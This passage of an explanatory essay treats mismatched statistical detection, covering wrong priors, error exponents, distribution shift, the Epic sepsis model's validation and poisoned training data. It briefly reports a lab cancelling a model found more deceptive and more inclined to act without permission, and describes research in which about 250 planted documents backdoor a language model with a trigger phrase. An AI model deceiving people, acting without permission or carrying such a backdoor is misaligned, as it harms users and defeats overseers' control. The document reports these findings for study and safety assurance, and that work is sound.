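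A hazard analysis provides some protection because the analysts start from losses and try to work out how the system could cause them, which they can do before anyone has written a safety argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) want to rebuild safety cases for frontier AI on established safety assurance practice, which requires a case to be defensible to others as well as convincing to its authors.

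OpenAI's guidelines also call for dissents and "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. Senior staff then have to approve the training run. Mowshowitz lists the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and would add the board and ordinary technical staff so that approval doesn't rest with one level of management. In its November account, OpenAI adds that an internal advisory group may review decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. All these people belong to OpenAI or its parent foundation, and any of them may want the next model to go ahead.

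In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. This is evidence that an unfavourable result can change a decision, although OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and could skip a version without much loss. Outsiders have less reason to favour release. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an independent review of its incidents with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR would have access to all the transcripts and could look for any evidence that the company had left out of its own account.

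## What a wrong statistical model costs a detector

The infection model will probably make more mistakes on patients unlike those it was trained on. A hazard analysis can identify that possibility, but it doesn't show how many more mistakes to expect. Mismatched detection gives that number for simple decision rules. Engineers use it for problems such as deciding from a noisy radar signal whether an aircraft is present.

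### The likelihood ratio test

Suppose that a hospital measures one substance in a patient's blood, on a scale where patients without an infection average 0 and infected patients average 2. In both groups, individual results scatter around the average in a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a variance of 1. The likelihood of a result under a hypothesis is the height of that hypothesis's curve at the result. For a result $y$, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

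$$\frac{f(y \mid \text{present})}{f(y \mid \text{absent})} = \frac{e^{-(y-2)^2/2}}{e^{-y^2/2}} = e^{2y-2}$$

A result of 1 is equally likely in both groups, so the ratio is 1. A result of 2 is about 7.4 times as likely in an infected patient.

The hospital should also consider how common infections are and how much harm each kind of error does. Let $p$ be the prior probability that the infection is absent, meaning its probability before anyone takes the measurement. Let $c_{FA}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $c_{MD}$ the cost of a miss (a missed detection). After seeing $y$, the expected cost of a warning is proportional to $p\,c_{FA}\,f(y \mid \text{absent})$, and the expected cost of staying silent is proportional to $(1-p)\,c_{MD}\,f(y \mid \text{present})$. The hospital should warn when silence would cost at least as much, which means when

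$$\frac{f(y \mid \text{present})}{f(y \mid \text{absent})} \ge \frac{p\,c_{FA}}{(1-p)\,c_{MD}}$$

This is the likelihood ratio test. If the probabilities and costs are right, no other rule has a lower expected cost. In the blood example, taking logarithms turns it into a threshold on the measurement itself:

$$y \ge 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p\,c_{FA}}{(1-p)\,c_{MD}}$$

If half the patients are infected and both errors are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the threshold is 1. An uninfected patient then has a 15.9% chance of a result above 1, and an infected patient has the same chance of a result below 1.

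### When the signal is weaker than assumed

Now suppose infected patients at this hospital really average 1, perhaps because they arrive earlier in their illness. Nobody has noticed, so the hospital keeps its threshold of 1. The false alarm rate stays at 15.9%, because uninfected patients haven't changed, but half of the infected patients now fall below the threshold. The average error rate is 32.9%, about twice what the hospital expected.

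Most of that increase comes from the two groups overlapping more than before. Even the best threshold for the new situation, 0.5, gives an error rate of 30.9%. The harder problem therefore accounts for 15 points of the 17-point rise, and the mismatched threshold for only 2. *Refined Statistical Bounds for Classification Error Mismatches with Constrained Bayes Error* (2024) uses the term "error mismatch" for those 2 points, the error rate of the rule in use minus the lowest rate any rule could achieve.

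When the error rate doubles here, perfect retraining would recover only 2 percentage points, and the hospital would need a better blood test to recover the rest. The average hides a change in the kind of error. Moving the threshold from 1 to 0.5 cuts misses from 50% to 31% and raises false alarms from 16% to 31%, so the mismatch matters more if misses are worse than false alarms.

### When the condition is rarer than assumed

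A wrong prior has a different effect. Suppose infected patients do average 2, but only 5% of patients are infected, not half. With the threshold at 1, both error rates are still 15.9%, so the overall rate is too. The hospital could do better by never warning anyone, which would be wrong only 5% of the time. The best threshold is $1 + \frac{1}{2}\ln(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.47, which gives an error rate of 4.0%. This time mismatch causes the whole gap of about 12 points between the two thresholds' error rates.

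But few doctors would want that threshold. Among 1,000 patients, 50 of them infected, the two thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Total errors | Total cost if a miss costs 19 times a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 | 8 | 159 | 301 |
| 2.47 | 6 | 34 | 40 | 654 |

The higher threshold produces a quarter as many errors but misses two-thirds of the infections. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side of the likelihood ratio test is $0.95/(0.05 \times 19) = 1$, and the old threshold of 1 is best again.

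The prior and the costs enter the test only through this ratio, so a mistake about one can cancel a mistake about the other. A hospital that wrongly believed infections were common and wrongly treated the two errors as equally bad could have the ideal threshold by luck, and could lose it by correcting only one of the mistakes.

### The price of a wrong prior

Varshney and Varshney (2008), in *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing*, give a general formula for the cost of a wrong prior. Let $p$ be the true probability that the condition is absent and $a$ the probability that the designer assumed. The expected cost is

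$$J(p,a) = p\,c_{FA}\,P(FA \mid a) + (1-p)\,c_{MD}\,P(MD \mid a)$$

where $P(FA \mid a)$ and $P(MD \mid a)$ are the false alarm and miss rates of the test designed for $a$.

Once the designer has fixed $a$, the two error rates are fixed as well, so a graph of $J(p,a)$ against $p$ is a straight line. The lowest cost that any test could achieve, $J(p)$, is a curve. It is zero at both ends, where the hospital already knows the answer without measuring anything, and it bulges upwards in between. The line can never go below the curve, because no test beats the best one, and it meets the curve at $p = a$, where the assumption is right. A straight line that touches a smooth curve without crossing it is a tangent, so

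$$J(p,a) = J(a) + (p-a)\,J'(a)$$

where $J'(a)$ is the slope of the curve at $a$. The cost of the mismatch is the vertical gap between the tangent and the curve. Here are some values for the blood test with equal costs, so that the expected cost is simply the error rate:

| Patients infected | Best threshold | Lowest possible error | Error if designed for 50% infected | Error if designed for 5% infected |
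|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 34.4% |
| 20% | 1.69 | 11.2% | 15.9% | 14.2% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 7.0% | 15.9% | 7.4% |
| 5% | 2.47 | 4.0% | 15.9% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 3.30 | 1.0% | 15.9% | 1.3% |

Small mistakes about the prior cause little loss because a curve bends away from its tangent slowly at first. Close to the tangent point, the loss grows roughly with the square of the mistake. If the hospital designs the test for an infection rate of 5% and the true rate is 10%, it loses only 0.4 percentage points. Large mistakes cause much larger losses, and their size depends on the direction of the mistake. The hospital loses 18.5 points if it designs for 5% and the true rate is 50%, but 11.8 points if it designs for 50% and the true rate is 5%.

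Varshney and Varshney consider people who know that priors differ but can't keep track of them all. A referee, for example, would judge fouls better by adjusting for how often each player commits them, but can probably remember only a few categories of player. Varshney and Varshney work out the best categories and the boundaries between them. If a blood test has only two settings, designed for infection rates of 5% and 50%, the hospital should switch between them where the two tangents cross, at a rate of 22.5%. The loss is then at most about 4 points for any rate between 5% and 50%. *Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2013) chooses the categories to limit the worst loss instead of the average one. With a single category, this gives the minimax threshold, which suits a designer who knows nothing about the prior.

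### More measurements can make a test worse

Averaging several measurements usually makes a decision more reliable because random errors cancel out, but it can make the decision less reliable if the detector's statistical model is wrong.

Suppose infected patients really average 0.8, but the hospital still assumes 2. It takes $n$ independent measurements of each patient and warns if the measurements average at least 1, the threshold that the likelihood ratio test gives for equal priors and equally serious errors.

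| Measurements | False alarms | Misses | Average error | Average error with the best threshold (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 57.9% | 36.9% | 34.5% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 65.5% | 33.9% | 21.2% |
| 25 | below 0.001% | 84.1% | 42.1% | 2.3% |
| 100 | below 0.001% | 97.7% | 48.9% | 0.003% |

As $n$ grows, the average for an infected patient approaches 0.8, which is on the wrong side of the threshold. Random scatter often carries an infected patient's average over the threshold when there is one measurement, but almost never when there are 100. The overall error falls slightly at first, because false alarms disappear faster than misses accumulate, and then rises towards 50%. A hospital that monitored only false alarms would wrongly conclude that the extra measurements had worked, because its false alarms would nearly disappear.

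The outcome depends on which of the two assumed distributions is closer to the true one. If infected patients actually averaged 1.2, the model would still be badly wrong, but the detector would miss 42% of them with one measurement and only 2% with 100. The dividing line is a true average of 1, halfway between the two assumed averages.

More data reduces the effect of a wrong prior, but it does not correct a wrong model of what infections look like. When 5% of patients are infected and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold on the average of $n$ measurements is $1 + \ln(19)/(2n)$, which is 2.47 for one measurement, 1.15 for ten and 1.01 for 100. With ten measurements, assuming that 50% of patients are infected instead of 5% raises the error rate by only about 0.05 percentage points.

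Measuring until the evidence is strong doesn't help either. In a sequential test, the hospital adds the log-likelihood ratio of each measurement to a running total and stops when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. If an infected patient's measurements average 0.8, each one adds $2(0.8) - 2 = -0.4$ to the total on average, so the total drifts towards "no infection". Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2022), in *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing*, prove that when the drift has the wrong sign, the probability of error tends to 1 as the limits are moved further out to require stronger evidence.

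### Error exponents and relative entropy

When the number of observations is large, engineers usually describe a test by how fast its errors disappear. The error exponent is the number $E$ for which the error probability falls roughly as $e^{-nE}$:

$$E = \lim_{n \to \infty} -\frac{1}{n}\ln P(\text{error after } n \text{ observations})$$

With an exponent of 0.5, each further observation multiplies the error probability by about 0.61, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes between four and five observations. With an exponent of zero, the error probability does not fall exponentially and may not fall at all.

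Engineers can find the exponent with the Chernoff bound, which *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) sets out for a general detector. Let $T$ be the score that the detector compares with a threshold $\tau$. For any positive number $u$, the score reaches $\tau$ exactly when $e^{uT}$ reaches $e^{u\tau}$. The chance that a positive quantity reaches some level is at most its mean divided by that level, so

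$$P(T \ge \tau) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{uT}]}{e^{u\tau}}$$

Choosing the $u$ that makes the right-hand side smallest gives the exponent for false alarms:

$$E_{FA}(\tau) = \max_{u>0}\big(u\tau - \Lambda_0(u)\big), \qquad \Lambda_0(u) = \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{uT} \mid \text{absent}\big]$$

For a blood measurement with mean 0 and variance 1, $\Lambda_0(u) = u^2/2$. The maximum is at $u = \tau$, so the exponent is $\tau^2/2$, or 0.5 for a threshold of 1. By the same reasoning, if infected patients average $m$ and the threshold is below $m$, the exponent for misses is $(m-\tau)^2/2$, which is also 0.5 when $m = 2$ and $\tau = 1$.

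Relative entropy measures how different two distributions are. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over a list of possible outcomes,

$$D(P \| Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

This is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when $P$ is true, which is the average evidence for $P$ over $Q$ from one observation. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and in general $D(P \| Q)$ and $D(Q \| P)$ differ. For two normal distributions with variance 1, it equals half the squared distance between their means, so for the blood test it is $2^2/2 = 2$.

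Relative entropy is the highest exponent a test can achieve for misses if the designer only needs to keep false alarms below some fixed level, such as 5%. If both errors have to disappear, the best exponent for the overall error is lower. It is the Chernoff information:

$$C(P_0,P_1) = -\min_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \ln \sum_x P_0(x)^{1-\lambda} P_1(x)^{\lambda}$$

*Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families* (Nielsen, 2022) shows how to calculate the Chernoff information exactly for any two normal curves of one variable. When both variances are 1, the Chernoff information is an eighth of the squared distance between the means. For the blood test, that gives $4/8 = 0.5$, the same exponent as the threshold of 1 gives.

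Relative entropy also limits the damage from mismatch in a single decision. By a standard inequality, the error mismatch is at most $\sqrt{2D}$, where $D$ is the relative entropy between the true and assumed joint distributions of cases and labels. When infected patients average 1 instead of 2, $D$ is 0.25, so the bound is 71 percentage points, but the actual mismatch is 2 points. The bound is very loose for most pairs of distributions because it must hold for all of them. *Classification Error Bound for Low Bayes Error Conditions in Machine Learning* (2025) studies how relative entropy relates to mismatch in tasks where the best possible error rate is already low, which allows tighter bounds.

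### How much a small mismatch matters

A designer rarely knows exactly how the true distributions differ from the assumed ones, but may be confident that the difference is small. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas calculated the worst error exponent a likelihood ratio test could have in that case.

They write $\hat{P}_0$ and $\hat{P}_1$ for the distributions assumed when the condition is absent and present, and $P_0$ and $P_1$ for the true ones. The assumed distributions determine where the test draws its boundary, and the true ones determine how often observations land on the wrong side of it. The exponent for misses is zero if

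$$D(P_1 \| \hat{P}_0) - D(P_1 \| \hat{P}_1) \le \hat{\gamma}$$

where $\hat{\gamma}$ is the threshold on the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio. This is the condition behind the failure with 100 measurements. With a true average of 0.8, the left-hand side is $0.32 - 0.72 = -0.4$, while $\hat{\gamma}$ is 0.

They then let each true distribution be anything within a "ball" of radius $r$ around the assumed one, meaning any $P_i$ with $D(\hat{P}_i \| P_i) \le r$. For small $r$, the worst exponent is

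$$\hat{E}_i(r) = E_i - \sqrt{r\,\theta_i} + o(\sqrt{r}), \qquad \theta_i = 2\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat{P}_i}\!\left(\frac{\hat{Q}_\lambda(X)}{\hat{P}_i(X)}\right)$$

Here $i$ is 0 for false alarms and 1 for misses, $E_i$ is the exponent when the assumptions are right, and $o(\sqrt{r})$ is a term that becomes negligible compared with $\sqrt{r}$ as $r$ shrinks. The distribution $\hat{Q}_\lambda$ is a blend of the two assumed distributions, proportional to $\hat{P}_0^{1-\lambda}\hat{P}_1^{\lambda}$, with $\lambda$ chosen to put the blend on the boundary between the two decisions. When the test makes an error, the observations usually look like a sample from this blend. The sensitivity $\theta_i$ is large if the blend differs greatly from $\hat{P}_i$.

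Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas illustrate the formula with yes-or-no observations whose assumed probabilities of "yes" are 0.1 and 0.8. These could be repeated swab tests that are positive 10% of the time in uninfected people and 80% of the time in infected people. With equal priors, the likelihood ratio test diagnoses an infection if at least 42% of a patient's swabs are positive, and both exponents are 0.347. For false alarms, $\theta_0$ is 2.27, so the worst exponent is about $0.347 - 1.51\sqrt{r}$.

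| Radius $r$ | Worst true rate of positive swabs in uninfected people | Exponent by the formula | Exact exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| 0.001 | 11.4% | 0.300 | 0.302 |
| 0.01 | 14.8% | 0.197 | 0.215 |

In the last row, the hospital would need about 60% more swabs per patient to be as reliable as it expected. The formula underestimates the exponent for larger mismatches. It gives an exponent of zero when $r$ is about 0.05, but the true exponent doesn't reach zero until $r$ is about 0.25, when 42% of swabs from uninfected people are positive.

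The square root makes the loss rise infinitely steeply at $r = 0$, and Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas conclude that the likelihood ratio test is very sensitive to mismatch. This is correct when mismatch is measured by relative entropy, which grows with the square of a small change in a probability. The loss is therefore roughly proportional to the change itself, and measured that way it does not rise suddenly near zero. Raising the rate of positive swabs by 1.4 points lowers the exponent by 0.05, and raising it by 4.8 points lowers it by 0.13.

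The formula also measures loss relative to the performance the designer expected, rather than the best performance possible. Within the same radius of 0.01, the rate of positive swabs in infected people could be as low as 74%. If the true rates were 14.8% and 74%, a test designed for those rates would have an exponent of 0.221, compared with 0.215 for the mismatched test. As with the weaker signal, nearly all of the loss comes from the problem being harder than expected. The formula is therefore useful for deciding how much margin to leave, for example in the number of swabs, but is of little use for estimating how much a better model would help.

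They also found that raising the threshold increases the exponent for false alarms but makes that exponent more sensitive to mismatch, so part of the apparent gain may be lost if the model is wrong. They studied Hoeffding's test too, which requires knowing only what the uninfected look like and treats anything sufficiently different as an infection. For the same false-alarm exponent, it is at least as sensitive to mismatch as the likelihood ratio test. They found that tests are more sensitive to wrong distributions than to an adversary who alters the observations by a similar amount.

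### The best that a mismatched test can do

Engineers sometimes use a mismatched test on purpose. *Soft Covering via Hypothesis Testing* (2026), which studies detectors for communication channels, notes that a designer may choose a wrong channel model because it is easier to compute with. *Generalized Chernoff Information for Mismatched Bayesian Detection* (Lee and Sung, 2012) works out how well such a test can perform if the designer keeps its formula but chooses a better threshold.

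After many observations, the overall error consists almost entirely of whichever kind of error disappears more slowly. Raising the threshold speeds up the decline of false alarms and slows down the decline of misses. The best threshold is therefore the one at which the two exponents are equal. Lee and Sung call the resulting exponent the generalised Chernoff information:

$$C_{\text{gen}} = \max_{\tau}\ \min\big\{E_{FA}(\tau),\, E_{MD}(\tau)\big\}$$

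If the assumed distributions are correct, this is the ordinary Chernoff information.

For the blood test with a true average of 0.8, the exponents are $\tau^2/2$ and $(0.8-\tau)^2/2$. They are equal at $\tau = 0.4$, where both are 0.08. This is also the Chernoff information for means of 0 and 0.8, so a better threshold removes the entire loss from the mismatch. The hospital was wrong about the size of the signal, but it was still right to average the measurements. The swab example is similar, since any sensible test would count the positive swabs.

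Changing the threshold can't fix a test that combines the observations in the wrong way. Suppose the hospital measures every blood sample on two analysers. Uninfected patients average 0 on both and infected patients average 2, but the second analyser is noisier, with a variance of 4 instead of 1. The hospital assumes the analysers are equally good and adds the two results.

| Method | Exponent per pair of measurements |
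|---|---|
| Give the noisy analyser a quarter of the weight (the correct test) | 0.625 |
| Ignore the noisy analyser | 0.5 |
| Add the two results (the mismatched test) | 0.4 |

The generalised Chernoff information of the mismatched test is 0.4, so the hospital would do better to switch the second analyser off. The two errors are symmetrical here, and the hospital's threshold is already the best one for its formula. This example is therefore an exception to Lee and Sung's statement that the ordinary threshold is always suboptimal for a mismatched test.

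Lee and Sung apply their analysis to energy detection, a common way to find a radio signal in noise. An energy detector adds up the squares of the measurements and reports a signal if the total is large. This would be the correct test if successive signal values were independent, but in many real signals each value depends on the one before. In their calculations for such a signal, the usual threshold noticeably reduced the exponent when the dependence was strong. The best threshold gave an exponent almost as high as that of the full likelihood ratio test. They also proved that the best threshold is never higher than the usual one, whatever the dependence.

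A designer has to know the true distributions to calculate the best threshold this way, and could then use the correct test instead. So the method is most useful where the correct test is too slow or too complicated to run on the device. A designer who doesn't know the true distributions could still try several thresholds on labelled cases from where the detector will be used.

### What the formulas assume

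The results on exponents depend on many observations of each case. An exponent describes a rate and ignores constant factors. For the matched blood test, $e^{-n/2}$ gives 61% for one measurement, while the true error rate is 15.9%. Even at 25 measurements, the formula's result is about 13 times too high. A hospital model usually receives a patient's results once or a few times, so the direct calculations for one measurement are more relevant to it. Exponents are more useful for radar, or for a monitor that processes a long stream of data.

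Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas also assume that the observations are independent and take values from a finite list. The finite list matters little in these examples, because the same condition for a zero exponent holds for the normal curves of the blood test. Independence matters much more. Suppose each pair of a patient's measurements has a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because one analyser processed them all. The matched test would have an error rate below one in $10^{23}$ with 100 independent measurements, but about one in 800 with 100 correlated ones, and adding more correlated measurements would never bring it below about one in 1,300. Treating correlated measurements as independent is also a mismatch, and here it is far bigger than a small error in the assumed averages.

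Finally, the theory treats the assumed distributions as known. A radar designer can write them down, but a neural network outputs a score without explicit distributions. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing Based on Machine Learning* (Braca and colleagues, 2022) partly addresses this problem. It gives conditions under which a learned classifier's error falls exponentially with the number of observations, and shows how to calculate the rate from part of the training data. That rate applies if the classifier is used on data from the same distribution as the training data. Otherwise, the developer needs at least some data from the place of use to find out how much worse the classifier will perform.

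## Distribution shift, poisoned data and unfairness as mismatch

A model can fail when the patients it is used on change, when somebody tampers with its training data, or when it works well for most people but badly for a minority. Researchers mostly study these problems separately. In 2020 Varshney claimed that all three "can be abstractly modeled" as mismatched hypothesis testing, and that machine learning researchers could therefore use existing results from signal processing on how much wrong assumptions hurt performance.

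Varshney's 2022 slides place the problems at different stages of model development. Social bias distorts the measurements, so that an exam score, for example, is a poor guide to someone's ability. Sampling at the wrong time or place affects which measurements end up in the dataset. Poisoning happens later, while developers are preparing the data. The stage matters because a social bias will usually be in both the training data and the new data, so comparing the two won't reveal it. The blood-test derivations below are the author's own, not Varshney's.

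### Three kinds of shift

One can split the joint distribution of features and labels in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

In the blood test, $x$ is the measurement and $y$ is whether the patient has an infection. The term $p(y \mid x)$ is the chance of infection given the result, and $p(x \mid y)$ is the distribution of results among infected or uninfected patients. Shifts are usually named according to which term changes.

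| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | More patients have borderline results, but each result means what it did before |
| Prior shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | Infections become rarer, but infected patients have the same results as before |
| Concept drift | $p(y \mid x)$ | Often $p(x)$, but not always | A new strain raises the measurement less, so a given result means something else |

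Manning's *Distribution shift*, a chapter of Varshney's textbook, uses these three categories and treats them all as epistemic uncertainty. Its example is a fictional Indian phone company that expands into East and Central Africa to offer credit through mobile money. Such a company could face every kind of shift at once. Its new customers may use their phones differently, they may repay at a different rate, and habits that predict repayment in India may not predict it in Kenya.

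Covariate shift can raise the error rate without making the rule wrong. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024) shows that $p(y \mid x)$ cancels in the ratio of a case's probabilities before and after the shift. A rule based on the correct $p(y \mid x)$ therefore remains the best one. Suppose half the patients are infected and the hospital starts to see only those with results between 0.5 and 1.5. The error rate rises from 16% to 38%, but no threshold does better than the old one. In practice, a model has only an estimate of $p(y \mid x)$, which may be worthless for kinds of patient that were rare in the training data.

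The weaker signal in the previous section was a case of concept drift. A result of 1 means a 50% chance of infection when infected patients average 2, and a 62% chance when they average 1. Prior shift also changes the meaning of a result. A result of 2 means an 88% chance of infection if half the patients are infected, and a 28% chance if only 5% are. But under prior shift, the change comes entirely from the infection rate, which a hospital can often estimate.

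*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) calls learning "hopeless" when the training and test distributions are unrelated. Any prediction about a new hospital therefore depends on an assumption about what it has in common with the hospitals in the training data.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the record-keeping software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

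*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, and random guessing would score 0.5. At Michigan, the model's AUC was 0.63.

For two normal curves with a variance of 1, an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 corresponds to means 1.0 to 1.35 apart, and an AUC of 0.63 to means 0.47 apart. The real scores don't follow normal curves, but the conversion gives an idea of how much weaker the signal was. In every 1,000 hospitalisations, about 66 patients developed sepsis. At the alert threshold in the study, the model would have warned about 22 of them, missed 44 and raised about 159 false alarms.

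According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms and suit attending physicians and nurses. This is true, but the model would then have missed more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, because AUC compares patients' scores with each other and doesn't involve a threshold.

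Epic's figures and Michigan's differed in several ways, including the hospital, the years and the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used billing codes to decide who had sepsis. The Michigan team thought that definition was too imprecise to be useful to doctors. So the two AUCs partly measure different tasks. Another suspected cause of the difference is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by relying on their suspicion.

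Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs between 0.54 and 0.72 for nine hospitals studied by Lyons and colleagues. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, at about 12% of admissions, had the lowest AUCs. Prior shift alone could not have caused this, because AUC doesn't depend on how common sepsis is if the score distributions for patients with and without it stay the same. A more likely explanation is that these hospitals had sicker patients in general, many of whom resembled sepsis cases without having sepsis.

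### What the second version recovered

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large collection of decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all adjusted it this way.

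| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with an alert who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. The new one did better at every site, so at least some of the old model's errors came from the model rather than from patients who were hard to predict. Mismatched detection attributes such errors to using the wrong rule. But Epic changed the type of model, addressed earlier problems in its method and added local adjustment all at once, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

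Even after local adjustment, the sites needed very different thresholds. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The table also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, whom Wong and colleagues excluded because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

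### Losses in other models

Patel and colleagues collected 22 outside studies of Epic's models, with over 2.3 million patients in total.

| Epic model | AUC according to Epic | AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
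| Death in intensive care (one study) | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The losses in AUC range from almost nothing to 0.15, and a hospital could not have predicted them from the developer's own figures. The intensive care model had the best reported AUC and lost 0.01, while the end-of-life model had nearly the same reported AUC and lost 0.13. Some of the outside studies covered only narrow groups, such as patients with cancer or COVID-19, so the averages don't describe a typical hospital. Results also varied widely between hospitals, with the deterioration model's AUC ranging from 0.63 to 0.85.

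Models can also lose accuracy over time in a single place. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) warns against attributing all of that loss to the model, because the classes may become harder to separate, as they did with the weaker blood signal. It also finds that what looks like a lasting failure to generalise is often a delay in adapting to new data. The behaviour of large pretrained models under long periods of drift "remains poorly characterized", according to *Drift Happens* (2026).

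### Poisoned training data

*Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests* (2020) defines a poisoning attack as tampering with part of the training data to mislead the model later. The model learns from a distribution that an attacker has altered, even though the patients haven't changed.

Suppose the hospital estimates the average for uninfected patients from past records, and an attacker replaces 10% of those records with results of 10. The estimated average rises from 0 to 1. The hospital still thinks infected patients average 2, so it puts its threshold halfway between, at 1.5. Its false alarm rate falls from 15.9% to 6.7%, but its miss rate rises from 15.9% to 30.9%, so the average error rate rises from 15.9% to 18.8%.

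The average error rate has risen by less than 3 percentage points, although misses have nearly doubled. All of that rise is due to mismatch, because the blood test is as informative as before and the old threshold would still give an error rate of 15.9%. If the attacker uses results of 30 instead, the estimated average result for uninfected patients becomes 3, higher than the average for infected ones. The hospital then warns patients with low results and is wrong about 65% of the time.

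The damage also depends on what the hospital estimates. So far it has assumed that results in each group have a variance of 1. If it also estimates the variance from the records, the poisoned results of 10 raise the variance for uninfected patients to 9.9. The likelihood ratio test then warns about results between 0.48 and 3.75 and treats anything higher as a sign of health, because the records contain supposedly healthy patients with very high results. The average error rate is 21%, and the patients with the most abnormal results get no warning. A hospital that recorded the full shape of the distribution, without assuming a normal curve, would lose very little accuracy, since the false results are far from the range where most close decisions occur.

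Attackers can also falsify data while a detector is in use. *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2014) considers a network in which sensors send reports to a central decision-maker and an attacker controls some of the sensors. If the attacker controls fewer than half, the most damaging strategy is to reverse every report those sensors send. If the attacker controls half or more, it can reduce the Chernoff information to zero, so the reports contain no information.

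In the blood test example, suppose many devices each report whether their own measurement of the patient is above 1. The error exponent per device is 0.314 if the attacker controls none of them, 0.177 if the attacker controls 10%, and 0.009 if the attacker controls 40%. In the last case, the hospital would need about 33 times as many devices to make up for the attack. These exponents are for the best possible rule, which takes the attack into account, so no other rule can recover the loss.

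Other attacks barely change the average error rate. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) tested an attack on image classifiers in which small changes to several training images make the model misclassify one image that the attacker never altered. The test trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models and detected the attack. But a mistake on a single chosen image would barely affect an error rate measured on ordinary images.

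The same is true of large language models, which learn from text that almost anyone can publish. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. Roughly the same number worked for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had learned from over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The experiment doesn't establish how many documents it would take to cause more harmful behaviour. Unlike in the blood test, where the damage depended on the proportion of false records, the effect depended on the number of planted documents, so collecting more data would not have diluted the attack.

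With mismatched detection, a designer can calculate how much harm a given attack would do, but not predict which attack will come. If the hospital starts discarding records above 5, the attacker can use results of 4.9. Replacing 10% of the records then moves the threshold to about 1.25 and raises misses to 22.5%. This attack does less harm than the earlier one, but it passes the filter. Unlike a new strain of bacteria, an attacker can adapt to the filter. The designer therefore has to decide what an attacker could do and calculate the worst case over those possibilities.

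### One rule for two groups

Suppose infected patients average 2 in a majority group and 1 in a minority group that makes up 10% of all infections. Uninfected patients average 0 in both. With a threshold of 1, the hospital misses 15.9% of infections in the majority and 50% in the minority. Out of 1,000 infected patients, it misses 143 of the 900 in the majority and 50 of the 100 in the minority. The overall miss rate of 19.3% looks only a little worse than the hospital expected.

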